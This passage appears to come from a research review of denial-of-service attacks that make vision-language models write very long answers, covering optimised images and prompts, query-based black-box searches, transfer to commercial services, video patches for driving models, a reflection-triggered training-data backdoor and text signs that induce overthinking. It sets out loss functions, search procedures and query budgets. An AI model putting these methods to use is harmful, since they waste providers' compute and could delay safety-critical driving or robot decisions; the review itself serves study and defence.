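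Research on text-only models suggests that such a request could use a lot of computation. In *BenchOverflow*, Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026) sent nine models ordinary requests for large amounts of text, such as 1,200 trivia questions about space exploration. They had not optimised the wording against a particular model. The answers were much longer than those to everyday prompts, and many reached the 5,000-token cap. A reminder to be concise shortened the longest answers on most of the models.

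A prompt can also produce long output without asking for it. Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, used an evolutionary search to assemble openings of three to seven English-like tokens for the text model Phi-3. The continuations averaged 1.4 times the model's context window, the length of text it is built to handle. With openings from a reinforcement learning attacker, the average rose to 2.7 times, and 46 per cent of those trials stopped only at the output limit. These figures can't be applied to VLMs, which Ni and colleagues tested on questions about a picture, with much lower output caps. But they make it less surprising that text accounts for so much of JPPO's effect.

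### Pixels alone, prompt alone and both together

To separate the effects of the prompt and the image, Ni and colleagues ran JPPO with only the pixels altered, with only the prompt optimised, and with both. The table shows energy use on MS-COCO as a multiple of the clean request's. The last column is an estimate of the pixels' share of the added energy. This share is the average of the energy the altered pixels add with the original prompt and the energy they add with the optimised prompt, divided by the total increase when both are changed.

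| Model | Pixels only | Prompt only | Both | Pixels' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 11.0 | 20.2 | 34.5 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.9 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 56% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 47% |
| InstructBLIP | 2.4 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 43% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 49% |

Attacking the prompt and image together used more energy than attacking either alone on all five models, by 29 to 84 per cent over the stronger single attack. Ni and colleagues call the effect synergistic, which would mean that the joint attack achieves more than the sum of its parts. This is true on two models. On BLIP-2, the joint attack used 34.5 times the energy of a clean request, against 30.2 times when the two separate increases are added to the clean request. On InstructBLIP, the figures are 5.6 and 4.4. The joint attack fell short of the sum on Qwen2.5-VL (5.8 against 6.3), LLaVA-NeXT (4.1 against 5.2)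 and MiniGPT-4 (6.8 against 7.6).

The 512-token cap makes synergy hard to detect in Qwen2.5-VL. Its answers to the joint attack averaged 441 words, probably close to 500 tokens, so synergy could hardly have lengthened them further. A higher cap might change the result, but for now the evidence for synergy comes from two older models.

On BLIP-2, JPPO's effect came mostly from the prompt. The optimised prompt alone raised the response time from 0.4 to 14.8 seconds, and altering the pixels as well raised it to 19.6. When pixel changes were limited to 2 brightness levels, they contributed nothing measurable, as the joint attack produced 197 words and the prompt with an unaltered image produced 212. On the other four models, the pixels and the prompt contributed about equally.

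JPPO's pixel changes are also not the strongest for BLIP-2. Verbose Images, which changes only the image, multiplied energy use by 21 in the same main tests, compared with 11 for JPPO's pixel changes and 20 for its prompt. Combining Verbose Images with an optimised prompt would better show how much an attack can achieve by using both the image and the prompt.

### Few exact loops, but plenty of restatement

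The long answers that JPPO induces rarely consist of exact repetition. Ni and colleagues counted an answer as a loop if it contained a block of at least 16 tokens three times, or a block of at least 32 tokens twice. On MS-COCO, 1.9 per cent of BLIP-2's answers and 1.6 per cent of MiniGPT-4's met this definition, and none from the other three models did. On ImageNet, 1.0 per cent of BLIP-2's answers met it, and none from the other four models did.

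A model can repeat itself in new words without triggering this detector. Ni and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rate 450,000 answers for quality on a scale from 1 to 5. It compared each answer with the original photograph and question, even when the model had received a different prompt. A high redundancy score means a worse answer.

| Score | Clean | Neutral long prompt | Optimised prompt only | Verbose Images | JPPO |
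|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.49 | 4.29 | 3.72 | 2.82 | 3.59 |
| Information | 3.66 | 4.01 | 3.07 | 2.15 | 3.44 |
| Redundancy | 1.43 | 2.04 | 3.45 | 4.08 | 3.32 |
| Usefulness | 4.05 | 3.92 | 2.98 | 2.91 | 3.38 |

On this scale, a redundancy score of 3 means noticeable repetition and 4 means extensive repetition or padding, so JPPO's answers repeat themselves considerably. They still stay closer to the picture than the answers Verbose Images produces. JPPO has no such advantage on scores based on overlap with human captions. On BLIP-2, it scored slightly below Verbose Images on BLEU-1 and CIDEr, a measure that gives more weight to distinctive phrases. The attacker sends the JPPO request and has no use for a good answer, so quality matters mainly because a service that watches for gibberish would be less likely to notice the attack if the answers are coherent.

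Even without exact loops, the answers may not end by themselves. When Ni and colleagues raised the cap for BLIP-2 from 512 to 1,024 tokens, the average answer on MS-COCO grew from 373 words to 727. If they used the same attacks at both caps, only answers that had reached the old cap could grow, each by at most 512 tokens, so at least 69 per cent must have reached it. Yet they also report that only 5.6 per cent of all final runs reached the 512-token cap. BLIP-2 on MS-COCO supplied a tenth of those runs, so at most 56 per cent of its answers could have reached the cap. The two results are compatible only if they rebuilt the attacks for each cap. If they did not, BLIP-2's answers behave much like LingoLoop's when the cap rises, even though the text keeps changing.

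### A mixed result against LingoLoop

Ni and colleagues compared JPPO with LingoLoop, the image-only attack by Fu and colleagues, on two models. Both attacks ran with greedy decoding and a cap of 512 tokens. The table gives averages for MS-COCO.

| Model and attack | Tokens | Seconds | Joules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LingoLoop | 502 | 18.8 | 5,056 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, JPPO | 511 | 23.6 | 5,528 |
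| InstructBLIP, LingoLoop | 495 | 34.2 | 5,002 |
| InstructBLIP, JPPO | 393 | 28.1 | 4,414 |

On InstructBLIP, LingoLoop's answers were a quarter longer than JPPO's. On Qwen2.5-VL, both attacks nearly reached the token limit, so it is unclear from the token counts which would produce longer answers without it. JPPO's answers there were 2 per cent longer but took 26 per cent more time. Reading a 200-word prompt takes far less than the extra five seconds, and average power was lower during the JPPO runs, so the machine or its software may have been running slower. The ImageNet results followed the same pattern.

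An altered image can thus reach the cap with the prompt unchanged, and an attacker who controls only the image has no other option. For that reason, not all later work has followed JPPO in altering the prompt. *ChronoPatch*, published two months after JPPO, changes only part of the image.

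## Attacks without access to the model's internals, 2025 to 2026

The attacks described so far need the weights of the target or a similar model, but companies keep the weights of models such as GPT and Gemini secret. An attacker can still send such a service many slightly different images and learn from the answers, or build an image using an open-weight model and rely on it also working on the target. The success of the first approach depends on what information the service returns with each answer.

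### Estimating a gradient from token scores

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *VLMInferSlow*, assume a service that returns the model's token probabilities along with the text. Their attacker tries to raise a score S:

S = N + 0.5 · L_eos + 0.1 · L_var

L_eos = −Σ 0.1^(N−i) · f_i(EOS)

L_var = −(1/N) · Σ D(g_i ‖ U)

N is the number of tokens in the answer, and f_i(EOS) is again the EOS probability at position i. The distribution g_i covers the 100 most probable tokens at that position, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1, and D measures its distance from the uniform distribution U. The score can include N directly because the method never differentiates the score.

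The other two terms, L_eos and L_var, are small. The factor 0.1^(N−i) is 1 at the last position and shrinks tenfold with each step back, so L_eos can't fall below about −1.1. L_var can't fall below −4.6. After weighting, the two together can change the score by about 1, as much as one extra token. They probably help because many small changes to a picture leave the length unchanged, and then only the probability terms can distinguish better changes from worse ones. On Flamingo, a small captioning model, optimizing for length alone made answers 64 per cent longer, using only the two probability terms made them 35 per cent longer, and using all three made them 128 per cent longer.

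To find out how to change the picture, the attacker estimates the gradient of S from queries:

∇S ≈ (1/q) · Σ μ_j · [ S(δ + ημ_j) − S(δ − ημ_j) ] / (2η)

δ is the current change to the picture, μ_j is a random noise pattern, and η sets the strength of the noise. The attacker queries the model once with the pattern added and once with it subtracted. If adding it gives the higher score, the picture moves towards the pattern, and if subtracting it does, the picture moves away. The size of the move depends on the difference between the scores. Strictly speaking, the formula estimates the gradient of the average score over many noisy copies of the picture. That average changes smoothly even though the length of any one answer jumps by whole tokens.

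Wang and colleagues ran 500 steps per picture with five patterns in each step. Each step takes ten queries, so a picture takes about 5,000. Five patterns give only a rough estimate, since a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values to adjust. The table shows the increases over clean photographs.

| Model | Length, MS-COCO | Time, MS-COCO | Energy, MS-COCO | Length, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
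| Flamingo | +128% | +106% | +115% | +103% |
| BLIP | +72% | +55% | +65% | +74% |
| GIT | +76% | +67% | +79% | +94% |
| Florence-2 | +52% | +42% | +52% | +47% |

Responses grew by a reported average of 82 per cent on MS-COCO and 77 per cent on ImageNet, although the four ImageNet results average 80 per cent. These models normally write short captions, so the gains amount to few tokens. In the published examples, a Flamingo caption grew from 6 tokens to 39 and a BLIP caption from 6 to 21. On three larger models, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and MiniGPT-4, responses to MS-COCO images grew by 47 to 79 per cent.

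Ordinary image damage can also greatly change the length of some of these models' captions. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to save space, lengthened BLIP's captions by 29 per cent on MS-COCO and 36 per cent on ImageNet. Random noise shortened GIT's captions by 18 per cent on one dataset and lengthened them by 43 per cent on the other. Both altered the images much more than the attack did, but they show that captions can lengthen without careful optimisation.

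To compute L_eos and L_var, the attacker also needs the service to return the EOS probability at every position and the 100 most probable tokens. The probabilities of the chosen tokens alone would not be enough. In that case, the attacker could still use response length, which gave half the gain on Flamingo.

### Searching with only the finished answer

In *ChronoPatch*, the attacker sees only the finished answer and uses only its length. The method first searches for small patches that produce a long answer when pasted over the photograph, then makes them less conspicuous.

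The search is a genetic algorithm, like the one used for sponge examples. It starts with 100 candidates, each a set of randomly textured patches, placed mostly near the centre of the picture and covering at most 5 per cent of it. The model answers the same question about every candidate. The program keeps the 32 candidates that produce the longest answers, then combines and randomly alters them to fill the other places. The alterations get smaller as the search goes on. The program also stores successful textures and sometimes puts one into a new candidate. The search ends when an answer reaches the output cap, or after 500 rounds.

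For the second phase, the researchers set a minimum length, 1.3 times the clean answer for BLIP-Large and LLaVA-1.5 and twice the clean answer for Qwen3-VL and InternVL3. The program fades the patches towards the original pixels until the answer is only just long enough. From there it tries 128 random changes within the patches and records for each one whether the answer stays above the minimum (φ = +1) or drops below it (φ = −1). The direction for the next move is

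d = (1/128) · Σ (φ_b − m) · v_b

where v_b is the b-th random change and m is the average of the 128 results. This is close to the estimate in VLMInferSlow, with a yes or no in place of a score. The picture moves along d or in the opposite direction, whichever brings it nearer to the original, and the program halves the step until the answer is long enough again. It repeats the whole cycle up to 50 times.

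The random changes have to be large enough to affect the answer, which is harder when they are confined to patches covering 5 per cent of the image. The researchers therefore multiply them by the square root of the ratio of total pixel values to those inside the patches, a factor of about 4.5. After 1,000 queries on Qwen3-VL-8B, the remaining change had an L2 norm of 10.4, compared with 25.1 for a standard method without this correction.

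The main tests used 1,000 photographs from each dataset and greedy decoding with no repetition penalty. The output limit was 512 tokens for BLIP-Large and 1,024 for the other models. The table gives the MS-COCO results. Its last column gives the share of four-word sequences that repeat an earlier one, first for clean photographs and then for attacked ones.

| Model | Tokens, clean → attacked | Length | Time | Energy | Repeated sequences |
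|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-Large | 23 → 30 | +48% | +48% | +41% | 0% → 3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 127 → 185 | +45% | +47% | +44% | 0% → 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 403 → 938 | +133% | +142% | +130% | 0% → 30% |
| InternVL3-8B | 244 → 1,022 | +320% | +293% | +250% | 8% → 66% |

The reported increase for BLIP-Large is 48 per cent, but the two average lengths give an increase of about 32 per cent. The gains on the first two models are not far above the 30 per cent that the second phase must preserve, so the fading may have removed some of the length gained during the search.

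The two newer models' answers came close to the cap and were far more repetitive. The search rewards length, so it will keep any patch that happens to start a loop, even though nothing in the method targets repetition.

Such patches seem to be common. *ChronoPatch* compares its search with two simpler ones on Qwen3-VL-8B. The full method reached the cap for 96 per cent of the pictures, a plain genetic algorithm for 67 per cent, and random search, which does not use earlier answers, for 63 per cent. Larger patches did not always work better. Answers grew by 69 per cent with patches covering 1 per cent of the picture, by 111 per cent at 3 per cent coverage and by 88 per cent at 10 per cent coverage. Larger patches have more pixel values to search through, which may explain the drop.

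The researchers also ran VLMInferSlow on the same four models. It lengthened MS-COCO answers by only 14 to 32 per cent, including 25 per cent on LLaVA-1.5, where Wang and colleagues had reported 79 per cent. The new tests set the same limit on how much of the image each method could alter, but VLMInferSlow was designed to change all of it.

### What the queries cost

The number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on the model. The researchers ran the search on four sizes of Qwen3-VL and counted the queries needed to reach the cap.

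| Model | Average queries to reach the cap | Success within 500 queries | Final increase in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 312 | 92% | +183% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 461 | 82% | +172% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 794 | 69% | +133% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1,093 | 36% | +110% |

RECITE also worked less well on the larger models in each family. If the trend continues beyond 32 billion parameters, 500 queries would seldom be enough to reach the cap on the largest models, although they could still lengthen the answer somewhat.

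The averages probably understate how many queries the attack needs, because they seem to leave out failed searches. In another test on the 8B model, the search reached the cap for 95.8 per cent of the pictures after an average of 961 queries. A failed search runs for all 500 rounds, with dozens of new candidates in each, so the failures alone would have pushed the average above 1,400 if it had included them.

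On the two older models, where answers stayed well short of the cap, the search kept improving for so long that stopping after 20,000 queries on LLaVA-1.5 or 40,000 on BLIP-Large lost 8 to 9 per cent of the final gain. Making the patches less visible took another 1,000 queries for the comparison above and up to about 8,000 in the longest runs. The researchers acknowledge that a person may still notice the patches, although the LPIPS scores for the whole picture are low, at 0.01 to 0.02.

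Each query during the search also makes the model write an answer. If these answers were about as long as those for clean images, 794 queries produced some 320,000 tokens. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a finished image adds about 535 tokens to an answer, so it would take about 600 uses to add that much text. An attacker who only wanted the service to write a lot of text could have sent ordinary photographs instead. The search is worthwhile if the attacker uses the same image many times or needs individual requests to be slow.

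### Moving an image to another model

Building the image on an open-weight model avoids these queries. Fu and colleagues used this method for LingoLoop because they expected a query-based attack to be expensive and easy for the provider to detect. Such images vary widely in how well they transfer to other models.

Wang and colleagues found almost no transfer for the older attacks. When they built images with NICGSlowDown and Verbose Images on some models and tested them on others, answer length changed by −9 to +18 per cent. The largest increase was on GIT, where plain noise had had a larger effect. However, the attack images were weak to begin with, because they were optimised for only 50 steps instead of the usual 1,000. Hidden Tail's images had also failed to transfer, even after 5,000 steps.

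LingoLoop transferred better. Fu and colleagues used smaller models to alter 200 MS-COCO photographs, then gave the images to Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Images built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B raised the average answer from 195 tokens to 357 (83 per cent). Random noise of the same size gave 231 tokens, so part of that increase did not depend on the optimisation. Images built on InternVL3-8B, which is from a different model family, raised the average from 191 tokens to 288 (50 per cent). On Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself, LingoLoop had made answers nine times as long.

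JPPO, in which the attacker optimises both the prompt and the image, transferred most strongly between open models. Ni and colleagues built inputs on each of their five models and gave them unchanged to the other four. The table shows the average response time in seconds on MS-COCO, with a column for each model that answered.

| Input built on | BLIP-2 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-NeXT | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 |
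|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Clean request) | 0.4 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| BLIP-2 | 19.6 | 17.0 | 22.5 | 12.3 | 17.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.4 | 24.0 | 18.9 | 16.3 | 14.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 3.7 | 23.7 | 27.5 | 14.7 | 18.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.9 | 16.0 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 12.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 3.6 | 10.7 | 16.8 | 7.5 | 23.6 |

Every transferred input took longer to answer than a clean request, on both datasets. Ni and colleagues express the loss in transfer as

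retained gain = (A_transfer − 1) / (A_own − 1)

where A_transfer is the amplification from an input built on another model and A_own is the amplification from one built on the target itself. Averaged over all pairs and both datasets, transferred inputs retained 51 per cent of the gain in time and 49 per cent of the gain in energy. The average covers very different cases. Inputs built on LLaVA-NeXT retained 98 per cent of the gain in time on Qwen2.5-VL, while those built on InstructBLIP retained less than 3 per cent on BLIP-2.

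These figures can't be compared directly with LingoLoop's, because the transferred inputs included the optimised prompt as well as the image. Any of the five models can read the prompt, but the changed pixels are fitted to one model's image encoder. On Qwen2.5-VL, the optimised prompt alone had raised energy use 3.4-fold, and transferred inputs raised response time on MS-COCO 3.7-fold on average. Most of the transfer could therefore come from the prompt, although the tests do not separate its effect from the image's.

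Adversarial images also lose much of their effect when the question changes. Fu and colleagues built LingoLoop images on Qwen2.5-VL-3B for the question "What is shown in this image?", and every answer reached the 2,048-token cap. When they reworded the question in four ways, the same model's answers averaged 550 to 611 tokens, less than a third of the cap but still four to eight times the clean length. Asked general-knowledge questions unrelated to the picture, such as which planet is closest to the Sun, the model wrote 129 to 209 tokens instead of 10 to 52. In the printed examples, it answered correctly and then kept writing.

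### Results on commercial services

Three of these attacks have been tested on commercial services. LingoLoop and JPPO rely on transfer from open models, while ChronoPatch queries the services directly.

| Service | Attack | Pictures | Change in length | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | LingoLoop | 50 | +23% | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LingoLoop | 50 | +31% | not reported |
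| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | JPPO | 500 | +7% (median) | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | JPPO | 500 | +12% (median) | not reported |
| GPT-5 | ChronoPatch | not stated | +82% | 2.25 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | ChronoPatch | not stated | +42% | 1.82 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | ChronoPatch | not stated | +38% | 2.29 times |

The transferred attacks had much less effect here than on open models. Fu and colleagues measured length in words, but do not make clear whether the LingoLoop answers were 23 and 31 per cent longer than answers to clean photographs or answers to Verbose Images. If they meant Verbose Images, the increase over clean photographs could be larger.

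The JPPO test is the largest. Ni and colleagues sent each of the 500 clean requests and its attacked version three times to each service, under the same settings. The median attacked answer from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was only 1.07 times as long as the clean one. The attacked answer was more than 1.2 times as long in 19 per cent of pairs on Gemini and 24 per cent on Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Some of those differences may be due to chance, since answer length varies between runs and averaging three runs doesn't remove that variation. The result on Qwen2.5-VL-72B was weak even though the 7B version was one of the five models on which JPPO had worked well. Strong transfer among small open models is therefore a poor predictor of results on a large commercial one.

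ChronoPatch's results are more worrying for providers because the attack altered only the image and left the prompt unchanged. However, *ChronoPatch* does not state how many pictures these results are based on. It gives a limit of 500 queries in total for each service, while a single picture on Qwen3-VL-8B needed 794 queries on average to reach the length cap. The tests on commercial services used smaller rounds and accepted answers well below any cap, so they may have needed fewer queries per picture, but 500 would still cover only a handful. If the limit was instead 500 queries for each picture, the number of pictures is unknown. The paper also does not report how much the results varied.

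The response times raise a further doubt because they grew by a larger factor than the response lengths on all three services, when time normally grows by a slightly smaller factor. The gap was clearest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where answers 1.38 times as long took 2.29 times as long to arrive. The models may have done extra reasoning that the token counts did not include, or the services may have been busier during some requests than others, which could easily distort an average over few measurements. The researchers sent clean and attacked requests in random order to guard against this, but random order works poorly in a small sample.

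Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is the only service that both JPPO and ChronoPatch targeted. Searching on the service itself gave a gain of 42 per cent, compared with a median of 7 per cent for inputs built elsewhere. Direct search plausibly works better, because it keeps only patches that have already lengthened that model's answers. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because the 7 per cent figure is a median over 500 pairs, while the 42 per cent figure comes from an unknown number of pictures. Both gains are far smaller than the multiples reported for open models.

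### Why changing what a model sees transfers better

Adversarial images made for purposes other than resource exhaustion can transfer well to commercial models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) made GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2, among others, mistake one picture for another, for example by identifying a photograph of one person as someone else. They built the images with ordinary projected gradient descent on several public CLIP models, which are trained to match pictures with text. In hundreds of attempts to change a person's apparent identity or get sexual content past a filter, success rates ranged from 22 to 100 per cent across six models.

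Zhang and colleagues contrast this with images meant to make a model break its safety rules, which transfer unreliably. They argue that different image encoders learn similar representations of what a picture shows, so an image that looks like a certain person to several public encoders will probably look like that person to an unknown one. The language model can then behave exactly as its developers intended and still give a wrong answer, because the encoder has misrepresented the picture.

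An attack on answer length has to change the model's behaviour too. The language model learned in training when to write the EOS token, and developers train their models on different answers of different lengths. The attacks also exploit details such as a particular model's hidden states or its tendency to repeat a word. This makes them more like the images that make a model break its safety rules, and it would explain why they lose so much of their effect on an unfamiliar model, but none of the transfer tests was designed to check this explanation.

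The same comparison suggests a limit on how much the reliable kind of attack could lengthen answers. Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker who can make the model perceive any picture but can't change how it responds. Such an attacker could make the model describe a crowded street when the user sees an empty one. The description would be longer, but it would end where a description of a crowded street normally ends. To keep the model writing until the output cap, an attacker would still need a picture that disrupts how the model normally stops.

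## Video, driving and robots, 2024 to 2026

Someone asking a chatbot about a photograph can usually wait for a slow answer, but a car or robot that uses a model to interpret its camera feed may have a deadline, because the scene keeps changing while the model generates its response. Video also makes the attack harder, since the attacker has to influence an answer that draws on many frames.

### Eight frames instead of one picture

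In *Verbose Samples*, Gao and colleagues attacked three video models, each of which received eight frames from a short clip. The attack keeps the EOS and uncertainty losses of *Verbose Images* but replaces the loss on hidden states with one on the frames:

L_frame = −‖[h₁; h₂; …; h₈]‖_*

Here h_j is the feature vector that the model computes for frame j. Neighbouring frames normally look alike, so a model can summarize the clip in a sentence. The loss pushes the frames' features apart, and Gao and colleagues reason that a model given inconsistent frames will generate more text to account for the inconsistencies.

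The experiments used 500 clips each from the MSVD and TGIF collections, with nucleus sampling and a cap of 512 tokens. The perturbation budget was 8 brightness levels, averaged over the frames. The table gives average tokens, seconds and joules for MSVD.

| Video | VideoChat-2 | Video-Vicuna | Video-LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14 / 4.8 / 153 | 77 / 13.1 / 429 | 60 / 12.0 / 442 |
| Sponge-style loss | 29 / 7.0 / 223 | 226 / 39.1 / 1,286 | 146 / 30.1 / 1,194 |
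| NICGSlowDown | 30 / 7.0 / 224 | 231 / 41.0 / 1,310 | 173 / 37.6 / 1,409 |
| Verbose video | 166 / 35.9 / 1,323 | 263 / 45.5 / 1,489 | 180 / 41.2 / 1,815 |

Across the three models, answers became on average 4.04 times as long on MSVD and 4.14 times as long on TGIF. The new method's advantage over the older NICGSlowDown loss comes mostly from VideoChat-2. Its answers were only 14 per cent longer than NICGSlowDown's on Video-Vicuna and 4 per cent longer on Video-LLaMA.

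Gao and colleagues tested each loss alone on VideoChat-2. The uncertainty loss produced 120 tokens, the frame loss 92 and the EOS loss only 28. The size of the perturbation mattered more than it had for images. A perturbation budget of 4 produced 42 tokens, 16 produced 450, and 32 produced 508, almost the cap.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether video needed its own attack. On VideoChat-2, a single verbose image produced 71 tokens, a clip of eight separately optimised images produced 105, and a clip whose frames were optimised together produced 166. On MSVD, clips built on one video model and given to another kept between 7 and 39 per cent of the added response length. In all these tests they fed the altered frames directly to the model as files, and they name the lack of a real camera as their main limitation.

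### One patch for many videos

Optimising a clip takes 1,000 steps, which is far too slow for a live feed. *VIDDoS* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a single patch in advance and pastes it into the same place in every frame of any video.

They argue that attacks made for single images fail on video because many models pool frames, merging their features before the language model reads them. A simple average illustrates the problem. If an attack shifts the features of frame j by d_j, the average over T frames shifts by

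(1/T) · Σ d_j

A change to one frame shrinks to 1/T of its strength. If the attacker changes every frame separately and the shifts point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, leaving about 1/√T of the strength. An identical shift in every frame keeps its full strength, which favours a patch that stays the same throughout the video.

The patch replaces the pixels beneath it, usually in the bottom right corner, where it is unlikely to hide other vehicles or traffic lights. Unlike a perturbation of 8 brightness levels, it is plainly visible. Three losses shape it. The first, as in RECITE, rewards the model for producing a repetitive target text, with extra weight on the opening tokens. The others are

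L_ban = P₁(Yes) + P₁(No) + P₁(EOS)

L_stop = −(1/K) · Σ log(1 − P_k(EOS))

where P_k is the probability at position k of the answer and the sum covers the first K positions. L_ban is there because the models were answering questions such as whether a driver should take over, to which the normal reply is a single word. Projected gradient descent lowers the losses over a collection of training videos, so the patch can't depend on the details of one clip. This requires the model's weights, but using the finished patch requires no further computation.

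The tests used two driving video datasets, BDD-X and D²-City, and a general one, VideoSimpleQA. Decoding was greedy and capped at 512 tokens. Each cell gives average tokens and seconds for clean videos, then for attacked ones.

| Model | BDD-X | D²-City | VideoSimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 28 → 334; 1.1 → 9.4 | 3 → 164; 0.7 → 4.9 | 89 → 352; 2.7 → 9.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 2 → 395; 0.16 → 15.6 | 2 → 255; 0.7 → 10.7 | 29 → 170; 1.2 → 6.9 |
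| Video-LLaVA-7B | 2 → 411; 0.4 → 11.5 | 2 → 234; 0.4 → 6.6 | 31 → 463; 1.1 → 12.7 |

The headline 205-fold increase in length is measured against a clean answer of two tokens. The headline latency increase of more than 15 times seems to be a mistake. On BDD-X, the patch added 15.4 seconds to Qwen3-VL's response, so it took about 97 times as long.

The attack's strength is less certain than it appears from these figures. For the same model and dataset, Tang and colleagues report 395 tokens in the main results, 173 in the tests of individual components and 487 in a test of sampling temperature, probably because some unstated setting differed. The patch was also less effective on some kinds of video. One trained on BDD-X made LLaVA-NeXT-Video write 487 tokens on D²-City but only 63 on VideoSimpleQA.

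The evidence that pooling defeats image attacks is also weak. Tang and colleagues found almost no effect when they adapted *Verbose Images* to video. On every model, the answers were about as long as those for random noise, so the adaptation itself may have failed. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, eight separately optimised images had made VideoChat-2's answers seven times as long. Tang and colleagues also tried a patch that made only small changes to the pixels, and Qwen3-VL still wrote its usual two tokens. If the patch was the same in every frame, averaging can't have cancelled it. A small change may be too weak when one pattern has to work for many videos.

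### When a late answer misses a deadline

To estimate the danger on the road, Tang and colleagues replayed driving video as a stream. The model answers a question about the most recent frames and can't start on the next request until it has finished. If request t takes r_t seconds and requests arrive every Δt seconds, the total delay is

c_t = r_t + max(0, c_{t−1} − Δt)

With one request per second, a model that needs 0.16 seconds per request keeps up. If it needs 15.6 seconds, the wait for an answer is 15.6 seconds for the first request, 30.2 seconds for the second and almost two and a half minutes for the tenth. This assumes that the software processes every request in order. A system that skipped to the newest frames would avoid the growing queue, but each answer would still come 15.6 seconds late.

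Tang and colleagues count a safety violation when the delay leaves a human driver less than 2.72 seconds to regain control. They calculated these violations from response times, without driving a car or measuring collisions.

Whether an attack breaks a deadline depends on the rest of the system too. Gu and colleagues write T for the normal time of the whole decision, D for the deadline, f for the attacked stage's share of T, and A for the factor by which the attack slows that stage. If the stages run one after another, the system misses the deadline only when

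A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f

Suppose a system normally decides in half a second and has a deadline of one second. To make it miss the deadline, an attack has to slow the writing of the answer more than 2.25-fold if writing takes 80 per cent of the normal time, or more than 6-fold if it takes 20 per cent. Gu and colleagues cite an attack on a car's object tracker that slowed the tracking stage 454-fold but the whole camera system only 28-fold.

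The effect of a missed deadline depends on what the machine does while it waits. In CARLA simulator tests for the driving system *SWIFT* (2026), the car kept its last throttle, brake and steering commands until the next decision took effect. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, the car succeeded on 52 per cent of routes and had a driving score of 75.6. The score fell to 50.2 at 500 milliseconds and to 11.3 at one second, when the car succeeded on 0.9 per cent of routes, or about 6 of 660 runs.

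*DrivingBench* (2026) had general-purpose AI models drive a real Toyota Corolla. The median time before a new motion command ranged from 4.9 seconds for OpenAI's Astra to 22.2 for Anthropic's Fable. With Astra, the car had typically driven about 4 metres since the camera took the latest picture the model had seen. But each command lasted only a limited time, so the car would stop if the model took too long. Stopping is safer than driving on blindly in some places but more dangerous in others, such as a motorway.

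Neither study involved an attack. The delays they studied affected steering and speed directly, whereas the VidDoS patch delays the answer to a question about the scene. A car that uses such answers only as advice might keep driving normally without them.

### A reflection planted in training

An attacker can also tamper with the model instead of the image. In *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model learns from altered training data and shows only when its input contains a trigger. Their trigger was a faint reflection, such as a bicycle mirrored in a windscreen.

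The researchers used DriveLM, a collection of driving scenes with questions and answers. In 10 per cent of the training images, they blended a second picture over the front camera view at 10 to 30 per cent strength to imitate a reflection. They put irrelevant text before the correct answers for these images, such as the promise of a funny story or a fake update notice. Two models fine-tuned on this data, Qwen2-VL-2B and LLaMA-Adapter-7B, learned to add the text when an image contained a reflection.

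Unlike attacks on unaltered models, this attack doesn't require computing a pattern of pixels for the target, and a natural reflection might set off the behaviour by chance. But the attacker must get tampered examples into the training data, and the reflection would have no effect on a model trained on clean data. Gu and colleagues point out that inspecting the input reveals little about such an attack, although a limit on output tokens still applies.

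The backdoor worked on 0 to 46 per cent of triggered inputs for Qwen2-VL and 13 to 43 per cent for LLaMA-Adapter, depending on the reflected object and the added text. Raising the share of poisoned images from 5 to 20 per cent increased its success rate on LLaMA-Adapter with bicycle reflections from 3 to 71 per cent, with only a small loss in answer quality.

Liu and colleagues inferred the delay from word counts instead of measuring response times. In their main example, the word count rose 29 per cent, from 177 to 229. The story appeared in only 28 per cent of those answers, so if the others stayed the same length, each successful trigger added about 186 words. The reflections were digital overlays on dataset images. They did not test physical reflections or a moving car, so the braking delays they warn about are also inferred.

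### A sign that makes a robot think

Many recent vision-language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (Han, Wu and Chen, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this with readable text in the camera's view. A sign gives the model a hard problem to reason about while it is supposed to be making a simple driving decision. The attack works on an unaltered model and needs no hidden pixel pattern.

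To find such signs, the researchers start with 1,500 candidate texts in five categories, including calculations, ethical dilemmas and planning tasks. They add each text to a road image and measure how much longer the answer becomes. They then split the most effective texts into five parts, such as the scenario, the conflict and the requested action, and recombine the parts with a genetic algorithm.

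Generating the full answer for every candidate would have taken too long, so the search scored candidates mostly on the first 32 tokens of the answer. Words such as "ethical" and "pseudocode" in those tokens tend to precede a long response. The score had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the full response time. The search used one model, Gemma3-27B, and needed only its outputs.

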